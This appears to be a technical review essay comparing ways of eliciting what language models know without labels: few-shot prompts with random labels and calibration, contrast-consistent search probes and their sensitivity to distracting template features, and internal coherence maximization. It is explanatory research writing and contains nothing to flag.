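They trace much of this to two biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the most common answer among the examples, and recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. When three positive examples came before one negative example, the model labeled nearly 90% of the test sentences negative, so recency outweighed the majority. A single example can be worse than none. On a dataset with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that example's topic. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many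 Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small instruction-tuned models on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the label on a single example significantly changed accuracy for most of them. Llama 3.1 70B can't have simply copied its one random label on Alpaca, since copying would have scored about 50%.

Zhao and colleagues measure these biases by replacing the test input with something empty, such as "N/A". In one prompt, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Their method, contextual calibration, corrects for the bias by dividing each answer's probability by the probability it got for the empty input. Suppose a real sentence gets 58% for positive and 42% for negative. The adjusted scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the sentence now counts as negative.

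A balanced set of examples doesn't remove the problem. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of two positive and two negative examples. Some orders scored above 85% and others about 50%, and most of the low-scoring orders made the model favor one label. Calibration raised accuracy a lot but still left large differences between orders. Adding more examples didn't reliably reduce the variance.

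Lu and colleagues also found that they could not reuse a good order on another model. One order scored 88.7% with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with a 0.8-billion one. The scores of the 24 orders had a rank correlation of 0.05 between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models they tested. An experimenter without labels would have to choose an order separately for each model, and Lu and colleagues propose a way to do this using only the model's own output.

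Newer measurements of average accuracy show much less variation. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with ten sets of examples, each in ten orders, using at least eight examples per prompt. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 points when they changed only the order and 2.3 when they changed the examples. GPT-5 nano, the only commercial model, was slightly more sensitive to order (2.3) than to the choice of examples (2.0).

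Individual answers are again less stable than averages. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* reports tests in which ten frontier models rated film reviews on a five-point scale, with 25 examples in the prompt. Across four orders of the examples, the answer changed at least once on 10% of reviews for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 33% for Llama 4 Maverick, with the other models in between. Placing some or all of the examples after the review changed 13.5–61.5% of answers, and placing them all after it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by 26 percentage points. However, a five-point scale has many borderline cases. In further tests with Qwen3-8B, reducing the scale to two classes lowered the share of answers that changed with order by 36 to 47 percentage points, so True/False tasks are probably more stable.

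The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested three diffusion models and two ordinary language models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one test, the words "true" and "false" stood for two safety classes, and the examples alternated between them. Llama showed the opposite of recency bias. With ten or more examples, it answered "true" 79–91% of the time when the last example was labeled "false", but only 28–44% when the last example was labeled "true".

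The choice of answer words also mattered a great deal. With the same film-review sentences and template, all five models gave reasonably balanced answers when the words were "strong" and "weak", but four of the five leaned heavily toward "positive" when the words were "positive" and "negative".

Contextual calibration fixed 16 of 45 one-sided cases in Guo and Yuan's tests. Subtracting the average score over the whole test batch balanced the answers in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. But subtracting the average works much like the even split Burns and colleagues used for calibration, and would fail in the same way if one answer were rare.

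These experiments on order used correct labels. The biases depend on which label words appear and where, so they should persist when the labels are random.

### How much of the gain is repair?

Random labels contain no information about which claims are true. When few-shot examples with random labels raise accuracy, the model must already have been able to do better, and the zero-shot prompt failed to bring that ability out. Part of the gain over zero-shot prompting that looks like elicited knowledge therefore comes from fixing a poor zero-shot format.

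Few-shot examples can raise accuracy even when all their labels are wrong. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight classification tasks with every example label flipped. When the task was to decide whether two questions were duplicates, zero-shot accuracy was 40.6%, worse than random guessing. Examples with flipped labels raised it to 71.6%, and examples with correct labels raised it to 78.4%, so most of the gain came from something other than the labels. This was the only task where flipped labels beat zero-shot prompting, and the zero-shot prompt was especially weak on it.

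Examples may add nothing where the zero-shot prompt already works. Random labels hurt on Gender, where zero-shot accuracy was within three points of the golden result. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* reports a similar result with correct labels. Qwen3-8B, an instruction-tuned model whose prompt listed the permitted answers, did 7 points better with no examples than with five per class.

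Elicitation is arguably meant to get a model to recognize a task, but a more elaborate method deserves less credit if examples with random labels already do this. If a method raises GSM8K accuracy from 51% to 68%, four examples with random labels would give 10 of those 17 points, so the method itself contributes the other 7. Min and colleagues similarly say that random labels raise the baseline for what a model can do without labeled data.

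Repairing the zero-shot format explains only part of the gain from few-shot prompting. On GSM8K, correct labels and bootstrapping both exceeded the ceiling for random labels, so better labels do add something there. Examples may also still help once the template is fixed, since removing a stray space from the prompts helped random few-shot prompting more than zero-shot. A cleaner test would improve the zero-shot template as far as possible, by naming the permitted answers and calibrating the cut-off, and then measure how much random examples still add.

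### Half True and half False

Shrivastava and colleagues made half the example labels True and half False. This balancing seems to have mattered little for random labels, because drawing each label independently gave similar results. It could matter more in bootstrapping. If the zero-shot template labels 95% of claims True, eight predictions drawn without balancing would all be True about 66% of the time (0.95<sup>8</sup>). Judging by Liu's results, the next round might then answer True to nearly everything. Drawing four True and four False predictions prevents this.

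But an even split is also the experimenter's guess about the task, as it was in calibration. Min and colleagues found that random labels worked even better when drawn in the same proportions as the real labels, so the mix of answers in the examples is useful information. Shrivastava and colleagues' training sets were roughly balanced, which made an even split a good guess. If only one claim in a hundred were true, the same prompt would contain fifty times too many True labels, and majority-label bias could push the model toward calling false claims true.

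## Do consistency probes escape dependence on the template?

Consistency probes do not use the model's output, which can change because of a bias toward one word or a stray space. They should depend less on the template if the model represents whether a claim is true in much the same way however the question is worded. Results from contrast-consistent search (CCS) do vary less across ordinary templates than results from zero-shot prompting, but adding a few words to the template can make CCS find a feature other than truth.

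### How CCS works

Burns and colleagues start from the fact that a claim and its denial can't both be true. CCS works in four steps.

1. Build a contrast pair from each question. For the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia, *x*⁺ could end with "I think this claim is True" and *x*⁻ with "I think this claim is False". Exactly one of the two texts is right.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations at the last token, written φ(*x*⁺) and φ(*x*⁻). Each is a list of numbers, often thousands of them.
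3. Normalize. The most obvious difference between the two halves is that one ends in True and the other in False, whichever is right. To remove it, subtract the average activation of all the texts ending in True from each of them, and do the same for the texts ending in False. Do this separately for each template.
4. Fit a linear probe, *p*(*x*) = σ(θ·φ̃(*x*) + *b*). Here φ̃ is the normalized activation, θ is a direction in activation space, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1.

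Training chooses θ and *b* to minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

L<sub>consistency</sub> = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

L<sub>confidence</sub> = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss is added to discourage this. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the True half of the Canberra pair and 0.2 to the False half. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If the probe gave 0.5 to both halves, the total would be 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

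To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the claim is true:

*p̃* = ½[*p*(*x*⁺) + (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]

For Canberra this is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the answer is True.

The losses don't determine which of the probe's outputs means "true". A probe that gives 1 to every wrong text and 0 to every right one is as consistent and confident as its opposite. Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations and kept the more accurate one, which requires labels. They also describe a method that doesn't need labels. If the probe puts two claims in opposite groups, one claim must be true and the other false, so the statement that both are true is false. Whichever group the probe puts that statement in is the false group.

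The normalization step also removes one source of template sensitivity. If a template makes the model lean toward True whatever the claim is, and this shifts the activations for all texts ending in True by about the same amount, subtracting their average cancels the shift. Calibration does much the same to a single score, and both methods have the same weakness when the training claims are mostly true or mostly false. If every claim were false, every text ending in True would be wrong, and subtracting the averages should also remove the difference between right and wrong. Canavan and colleagues tested this on mathematics solutions. As expected, CCS did significantly worse when all the training solutions were right, but, puzzlingly, it did at least as well as with a balanced set when they were all wrong.

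### Less variation across templates

The table compares CCS with other methods on the ten datasets and five models from the 2022 zero-shot experiment. All figures are percentages, and the standard deviation is across templates.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Top principal component | 70.1 | 4.1 |
| Two-cluster search | 70.2 | 3.7 |
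| Supervised probe | 83.7 | 2.4 |

CCS roughly halved the standard deviation and came fairly close to the supervised probe, which uses the same activations but trains on correct labels. The standard deviation fell most for UnifiedQA, from 7.1 to 2.7. It rose slightly for T0, which is not in the averages, from 2.7 to 3.3.

The two methods in the middle of the table use the same normalized contrast pairs as CCS, but not its losses. Both subtract one half of each pair from the other. The first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most, and the second searches for a direction along which they form two tight clusters. The methods reduce the standard deviation by 2.0 and 2.4 points, compared with 2.9 for CCS, so most of the reduction probably comes from what they share with CCS rather than from its losses.

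Burns and colleagues trained CCS on all of a dataset's templates together. A direction that works on only one template gets a high overall loss, so training favors directions that work across templates. Zero-shot prompting has no such step, since it uses each template separately. The scoring also helped CCS a little. It kept the better of two opposite readings, so accuracy on a test set couldn't fall below 50%, while a bad zero-shot template can do worse than chance.

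A fairer comparison would train a separate probe for each template, or average each question's zero-shot scores over all the templates. Burns and colleagues came closest to this when they studied how much data CCS needs. They trained it on pairs from a single template, tested it on all the templates, and found that it often did well with few examples. But they chose the template with the highest zero-shot accuracy, and identifying it requires labels.

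*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) compared training on one template with training on several and found no major difference in accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about text passages, training on one template was slightly less accurate for two of three models. On film reviews, it was slightly more accurate for the largest model and varied less between runs. This suggests that pooling templates adds little accuracy, but it doesn't show how much probes trained on different single templates would differ.

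There is some evidence that the direction CCS finds isn't tied to one template. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on others with different questions and answer words. After training on Amazon product reviews, it averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly above the 71.2% from training and testing on the same dataset.

### A misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues also tried to push the model's output toward wrong answers by starting each prompt with seven questions and absurd answers, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

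The prefix badly hurt only UnifiedQA. For the other five models, zero-shot accuracy changed by at most 3.2 points, and GPT-J's improved. DeBERTa lost more accuracy with CCS (3.1 points) than with zero-shot prompting (0.8).

The result for UnifiedQA also depends on whether the probe uses activations from the model's encoder, which processes the input, or its decoder, which produces the output. CCS stayed accurate on the encoder's activations, but its accuracy on the decoder's fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as zero-shot accuracy did.

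The false answers may not have caused the problem. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have just handled the unfamiliar text badly. On film reviews, the prefix made "positive" and "negative" less probable relative to irrelevant words, many of them numbers. The problem may therefore have been partly a breakdown in output format, as in the zero-shot experiments with bad layouts. The result still favors probes, because the answers could be read from the encoder even when the output had become much less useful.

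An experiment with DeBERTa shows the same advantage more clearly. Burns and colleagues used a version of the model without the extra fine-tuning that its zero-shot tests needed. Their template put the answer before the product review instead of at the end, so the output at the last token had little to do with the answer. A zero-shot method adapted to this layout scored 71.6%, while CCS scored 93.7%.

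### Any yes/no feature can reach zero loss

CCS relies on the idea that few features other than truth are consistent between a claim and its denial. Farquhar and colleagues prove that its losses don't single out truth.

Let *h* be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question *q*. Define a probe by *p*(*x*⁺) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*(*q*). Their first theorem states that this probe has the lowest possible loss and that its averaged prediction is *h*(*q*). The proof substitutes the probe into the formulas:

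- Consistency loss: [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0.
- Confidence loss: min{*h*, 1 − *h*}² = 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0.
- Averaged prediction: ½[*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] = *h*.

The questions "Are cats mammals?" and "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" both have the answer yes. Let *h* be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't.

| Text | Truth probe | Animal probe |
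|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? No | 0 | 0 |
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? No | 0 | 1 |

In both columns, the values for each question add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both probes have zero loss. Their losses give no reason to prefer either, although the truth probe answers yes to both questions and the animal probe gets Canberra wrong.

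The theorem proves that such probes exist but doesn't prove that CCS will find them. A linear probe may be unable to compute a given *h* from the activations, and its outputs can approach 0 and 1 but never reach them. Training may also favor truth in practice. But then the success of CCS depends on the model, the optimizer and the prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues see no principled reason to expect any of these to favor truth.

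### Banana, Shed and Alice

To see whether CCS finds other features in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added one to film-review prompts by ending a random half with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". Their main model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model from DeepMind. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which for CCS change only the probe's starting values.

The unsupervised methods classified the reviews accurately without the extra words Banana and Shed, but accuracy fell to about 50% with them. PCA and k-means clustering mostly separated Banana from Shed instead. CCS results varied by seed, and many seeds classified the two words perfectly. Burns and colleagues would have kept only the lowest-loss run of ten, but that may not help when a probe for the wrong feature can reach the same loss.

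The effect varied by task and model. On a task about the topics of short texts, PCA and k-means still found the right answer with Chinchilla despite the added words. An instruction-tuned version of T5 was less affected.

The next experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her view of the review, randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. For the instruction-tuned T5, the effect was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her view several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes could be detecting whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than representing Alice's beliefs.

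A third version of the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and included examples in which she avoided the topic "company" even when it was correct, but it never stated her view of the text in question. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give. They remained fairly accurate on other topics, and PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate on both kinds of text.

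Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce this last result with Mistral-7B. Most of their CCS probes stayed accurate, and none predicted Alice's view instead. They think the most likely reason is that Mistral is much smaller than Chinchilla. With zero-shot prompting on the same task, accuracy on texts about companies fell from 96% to 39% when the prompt included Alice's dislike of capitalism, so here the misleading template affected the model's output much more than it affected the probes.

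### Why the most prominent feature wins

A contrast pair seems to protect CCS from words like "Banana", because both halves of the pair contain the same word. Laurito and colleagues explain how the word can still matter. Besides representing the word and the answer separately, the model may represent their combination. Suppose one direction in activation space has these values:

| Text ends with | Value |
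|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 |
| positive. Shed | −1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 |
| negative. Shed | +1 |

Half the prompts end in each word, so the average value is 0 for both the "positive" and the "negative" texts, and normalization changes nothing. Within each pair, the two halves have opposite values, as the consistency loss requires. A probe that uses this direction will label every Banana review positive and every Shed review negative.

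Both the sentiment of the review and this combination can satisfy the losses, and CCS tends to find whichever varies more in the activations. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, traced this to the confidence loss by removing each loss in turn. On film reviews with Llama-2-7B, CCS scored 87% with both losses, 81% with only the confidence loss, and 60% with only the consistency loss. The confidence loss pushes the probe toward directions with large variation, because small differences in activation can't produce probabilities near 0 or 1. This often helps, since the answer is usually one of the main things that varies between the halves of a contrast pair. When something else varies more, the confidence loss pushes the probe toward that instead.

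CCS and PCA therefore behave alike. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same answer more often than their accuracies alone would predict, even though PCA ignores consistency.

### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues propose a fix called cluster normalization. They average the activations of the two halves of each pair, which should cancel whatever distinguishes the correct half from the incorrect one but keep features common to both, such as "Banana". They then cluster the averages and normalize the activations within each cluster.

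In the example above, the Banana reviews would form one group. Every "positive" text in that group has the value +1, so the average is also +1 and subtracting it leaves 0. The same happens to the "negative" texts, and the distracting direction disappears. The review's sentiment remains because the group contains both good and bad reviews.

When film-review prompts contained added random words, cluster normalization raised probe accuracy on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77% for CCS and from 51% to 81% for PCA. A supervised probe reached 94%. When the prompts included Alice's stated opinion, normalization raised CCS from 56% to 77%, but PCA only from 68% to 69%.

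Cluster normalization helped much less in a 2026 test by Canavan and colleagues, where it did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA. They gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to a mathematics problem and added that a professor had given a particular answer, which matched one of the two at random. The method may have failed to help because the professor's answer was a different number for each problem. The prompts would then not form two distinct groups as they do with Banana and Shed, and a clustering algorithm might not separate them by which solution the professor agreed with.

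### Three templates for the same questions

Farquhar and colleagues also compared three templates that an experimenter might reasonably choose for TruthfulQA, since few people would end their prompts with "Banana". The default template gives a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The literal template adds an instruction to "interpret each question literally", research each answer carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The professor template addresses these instructions to a Professor Smith and introduces the text that follows as the professor's responses. The wording came from the creators of TruthfulQA, who had found that it improved a model's written answers.

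On Chinchilla, with 50 seeds per method, the default template gave lower accuracy than the other two, most clearly for PCA and k-means. True and false answers also formed clearer groups in the activations under the longer templates. The differences were less systematic for two T5 models. Accuracy on the original T5 was mostly at chance under every template. On the instruction-tuned version, k-means did clearly better under the professor template.

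Laurito and colleagues reran the comparison with Mistral-7B. Accuracy on TruthfulQA varied too much between runs to support a conclusion, and they thought many of the questions were ambiguous. They relied instead on CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements, many of them designed to trick a model. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
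| Zero-shot | 72 | 71 | 65 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 65 | 74 | 76 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

Here each probe was trained on a single template, which makes the comparison with zero-shot prompting fairer than the one from 2022. Across the three templates, accuracy varied by 10 points for CCS, 13 for PCA and 7 for zero-shot prompting. A probe trained on only one template therefore doesn't always have the smaller spread that Burns and colleagues found, though three templates and one model aren't enough to show that probes are generally more sensitive than zero-shot prompting.

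The supervised probe got 81% under all three templates, so the activations must have contained enough information to separate true from false statements equally well each time, though perhaps along different directions. The unsupervised methods missed some of this information under the default template. Laurito and colleagues think the results differ because the prompt changes which knowledge is brought out, much like simulating a more expert speaker. The constant supervised accuracy suggests a simpler explanation, that the longer templates made truth more prominent in the activations without adding information about it. In their plots, true and false statements lined up slightly better with the main direction of variation under the longer templates, which fits this explanation.

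### Is "interpret each question literally" irrelevant wording?

Farquhar and colleagues describe the TruthfulQA result as sensitivity to irrelevant aspects of a prompt. They argue that if the probes were detecting truth, an instruction to take the questions literally shouldn't matter.

For some questions, that instruction arguably changes the question itself. Suppose the question is what happens if you break a mirror, and the proposed answer is that you get seven years of bad luck. That answer describes the superstition correctly, but it's false as a claim about the world, and TruthfulQA counts it as false. The default template allows both readings, while the literal template rules out the one about the superstition. A gain in accuracy on such questions would come from specifying the task better, much as changing "politically left-wing" to "factually correct" specifies it better for the statements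 in LIAR.

This clarification can't easily explain all the effects of the longer templates. Telling a model to research carefully doesn't change which answers are correct, and neither does attributing the responses to a professor. An instruction to reply "I have no comment" doesn't fit a format that allows only True or False. Because the literal template adds all its instructions at once, the experiment can't separate the effect of the clarification from the effects of the other instructions.

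The zero-shot results on CommonClaim also count against clarification as the main cause. If the default template left the question unclear, the literal one should have helped zero-shot prompting too. But accuracy barely changed for Mistral-7B, fell from 69% to 64% for Llama-3-8B, and rose from 54% to 59% for Phi-2, a smaller model. Bias toward one answer token may have affected these scores, so this evidence is inconclusive. A better test would label each answer twice, once for literal truth and once for agreement with popular belief, and check which labels a probe matches under each template.

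If the clarification does matter, the choice of template isn't entirely arbitrary. An experimenter who wants literal truth has a good reason to ask for it, with or without labels. There is no similar reason to choose the Professor Smith template, although CCS scored three points higher with it than with the literal template on CommonClaim.

### Fitting the two results together

Burns and colleagues measured how much accuracy varies within a set of ordinary templates, while Farquhar and colleagues asked whether anything justifies using one template instead of another. Accuracy can vary less on average even if there is no justification for choosing a particular template.

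The remaining variation is also large enough to matter. If accuracy across templates roughly follows a normal distribution, the best and worst of nine templates will differ by about three standard deviations on average. That is about 18 points for calibrated zero-shot prompting and between 9 and 10 for CCS. Training on several templates may narrow the gap, and some later probes also require similar answers to paraphrases of a question. Neither approach prevents a probe from relying on a feature that is prominent under every template. If all the templates included Alice's opinion, a probe's answers could agree perfectly across them and still track what Alice thinks.

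Burns and colleagues could reply that only a few features will behave like truth, so someone could check each one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth.

More recent work has found that, besides wording, unsupervised probes are sensitive to the random seed and to which token's activations they use. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS on nine datasets with 30 random seeds each. Accuracy was almost identical across seeds on several datasets, but on a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, it averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points. Reading the activations one token later, at the full stop after the answer, raised the average to 85% and lowered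 the standard deviation to 6 points.

PCA was far more sensitive to this choice. On statements about cities, its accuracy was 99% at the answer word and 51% at the full stop. On Amazon reviews, it fell from 94% to 53%. CCS lost only about a point on each, as did a new method from Schouten and Bloem, which looks for directions where the two halves of a pair nearly cancel relative to how much the activations vary there. The truth was still easy to find at the full stop, but it was apparently no longer what varied most. Since Burns and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, ending a template with a full stop could reduce a PCA probe's accuracy from near-perfect to chance.

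## Does coherence maximization escape dependence on the template?

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) labels a whole dataset at once, so the answer to one question can help correct the answer to another. This could make up for some faults in a template, such as a bias toward True. But ICM computes every probability using the same template wording, and no published study appears to have measured how changing that wording affects its accuracy. The most direct evidence comes from the stray space accidentally left at the end of the original prompts.

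### How the search works

Wen and colleagues score a set of labeled examples, *D*, in two parts. Mutual predictability adds up the log-probability of each label *y*<sub>i</sub> when the prompt contains its input *x*<sub>i</sub> and all the other labeled examples:

P(*D*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> log *p*(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>, all of *D* except example *i*)

The consistency penalty counts contradictions, where *c*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the labels on two examples contradict each other and 0 otherwise:

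I(*D*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *c*(*i*, *j*)

The score is U(*D*) = α·P(*D*) − I(*D*). The experimenter decides what counts as a contradiction, such as labeling two opposite claims both True. The weight α starts at 50, but Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels. They did not need correct answers to make this change.

With 2,000 claims there are 2<sup>2000</sup> possible labelings, so ICM builds up a good one gradually:

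1. Label eight random examples at random, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Unlabeled examples that share a consistency rule with labeled ones get about 100 times the usual weight.
3. Give it whichever label the model finds more probable, given all the other labels.
4. Repair contradictions. For a contradictory pair, try every consistent way of labeling the two examples, and adopt the best one if it raises the score.
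5. Compare the new score with the old one. If the change, Δ, is positive, keep the new labels. If not, keep them with probability exp(Δ/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* falls as the search goes on.

After *n* proposals, *T* is 10/(1 + 0.99 ln *n*), down to a minimum of 0.01. A proposal that lowers the score by 5 therefore has a 61% chance of acceptance at the start and a 6% chance at the hundredth proposal. Accepting some bad steps early helps the search escape a poor starting position. The repair comes before the comparison because a correct new label may contradict several wrong old ones, which might otherwise lead the search to reject it.

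Starting with eight random labels is a compromise between starting with none and labeling every example. With no labeled examples, the model did little better than guessing. When Wen and colleagues labeled every example at the start, either at random or zero-shot, the search often got stuck. The accuracy of the eight labels matters less. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, starting from eight wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

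### Four claims

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one claim in each pair should be True, which leaves four of the sixteen possible labelings. The table shows scores for three of these and for one labeling that breaks the rule. The scores use invented probabilities and α = 50. The double sum counts each contradictory pair twice.

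| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | 50 × P(*D*) | I(*D*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The correct labeling beats the other two consistent ones. The third labeling does badly because it marks both honesty and hacking tests as harmless, so its labels don't help predict one another.

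With these numbers, though, labeling everything True scores best, because a model shown three True labels predicts a fourth. At α = 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score no more than a 4% drop in the probability of a single label does. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so they added the repair step. Without any consistency rule, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every claim the same label.

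The second labeling is just as orderly as the first but follows the opposite rule, marking the worse conduct True each time. The word "harmless" in the claims makes the first labeling more natural to the model. CCS's losses don't favor either labeling, so CCS needs labels or an extra trick to determine which end of its probe means "true", whereas ICM gets this information from the template.

### Results against golden and human labels

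In the main experiments, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label between 2,048 and 2,560 training examples per dataset. They then fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on the labels (8B for GSM8K, 70B for the other two datasets) and measured its accuracy on separate test questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ICM | Benchmark or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
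| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 53.0 |

ICM and golden labels differ by about a point, which is close to the variation between runs. On Alpaca, the human training labels came from one annotator per example, while the test labels were a majority vote of four, so ICM beat a fairly noisy form of supervision. The TruthfulQA result needs a caveat, because the consistency rule there carries information about the correct labels. CCS did much worse even though its figures come from the best layer and the better of each probe's two readings.

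For the zero-shot baseline, Wen and colleagues used a separate prompt that Anthropic had developed to make its own base models behave like general assistants. They call it highly optimized, but accuracy was only 48% on GSM8K, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA. The prompt may have been a poor choice for getting Llama to judge claims, since it was written for assistant conversations and formats that work well on one model often don't on another.

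The 29-point difference between zero-shot and ICM on GSM8K can't all be credited to the search, because ICM also benefits from a different prompt and from fine-tuning. In few-shot prompting, worked examples with random labels already close more than half of the gap to golden labels. Comparing ICM with golden labels is much cleaner, since mainly the source of the labels changes.

### One template in every step

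Each example in the search ends with "I think this Claim is", followed by True or False. For Alpaca, the claim is that "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". The search uses probabilities computed with this wording to propose a label, choose between repairs and decide whether to keep the result.

Scoring 256 labeled examples requires 256 prompts, each with 256 filled-in copies of the template. A single evaluation of the score therefore uses 65,536 copies, all with the same wording and the same faults. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on many templates together, but ICM has no equivalent step.

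Some template faults should still matter less than in zero-shot prompting. The worked examples show the model which words count as answers. In paired comparisons such as those in Alpaca, the consistency rule makes one claim in each pair True and the other False, which cancels a general bias toward True much as calibration does. The rule is weaker on GSM8K because every solution to a problem may be wrong.

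Repetition can't fix a template whose question is wrong or unspecified. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the research on Anthropic's website, Wen and colleagues write that ICM still needs a person to describe the task, as their test with poems about the sun illustrated.

ICM's version for larger datasets depends more directly on the template's zero-shot performance. It labels every example zero-shot, splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, relabels the part left out, and repeats. This avoids fitting every example into one prompt, but a bias in the zero-shot labels affects the whole starting set, whereas the original version starts with only eight random labels. The consistency repair has to remove that bias before the model learns it.

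A theoretical account of coherence also doesn't determine which template to use. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define coherence as the joint log-probability of all the labels, which the model computes by predicting them one after another. They study a setting where a learner has a few correct labels and must choose among the many labelings that fit them. They prove that, among methods that penalize labelings that are improbable under a prior, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the prior closest to the process that produced the true labels. In practice, the prior is a pretrained model.

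The probabilities depend on both the model and its prompt, so a different template gives a different prior. Under the theorem, the best prior is the one closest to the truth, but identifying it would require correct labels or some substitute for them.

ICM also scores a set of labels by the probability of each label given all the others, which differs from the set's joint probability. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.89 to two related claims both being True, 0.09 to both being False, and 0.01 to each mixed case. The joint probability favors True/True by almost ten to one. Under ICM, each True label has a probability of 0.89/0.90 = 0.99 given the other, and each False label has 0.09/0.10 = 0.90. The products are 0.98 and 0.81, so True/True scores only 1.2 times as high. The score depends heavily on how well the labels fit together and much less on how plausible they are to begin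 with. A small change in the prompt's wording could therefore change which of two coherent sets scores higher.

### The trailing space

The prompts in the ICM code ended with a space after "I think this Claim is". Shrivastava and colleagues noticed the problem when they found that the most probable next tokens after their zero-shot prompts were mostly numbers.

The same effect led Llama to give a distance in kilometres instead of the capital of France. In its training text, a separate space is rarely followed by anything but a number. When Shrivastava and colleagues compared the answer tokens, the model still gave " True" and " False" higher probability than the versions without a leading space, so there would have been two spaces in a row before the answer.

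Losing probability to numbers doesn't necessarily change a zero-shot answer, because the truth score compares only True with False. If the space cut the probability of True from 0.30 to 0.03 and that of False from 0.10 to 0.01, the score would be ln 3 = 1.10 with or without the space. The answer changes only if one probability shrinks by a large enough factor relative to the other that the score crosses zero. This may be why removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy only a little.

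Removing the odd spacing helped few-shot prompts with random labels more than zero-shot prompts. Shrivastava and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the spacing recurs in every worked example, which makes the whole prompt look less like ordinary text. Another is that when zero-shot accuracy is near chance, a cleaner format helps little until examples make the task clear.

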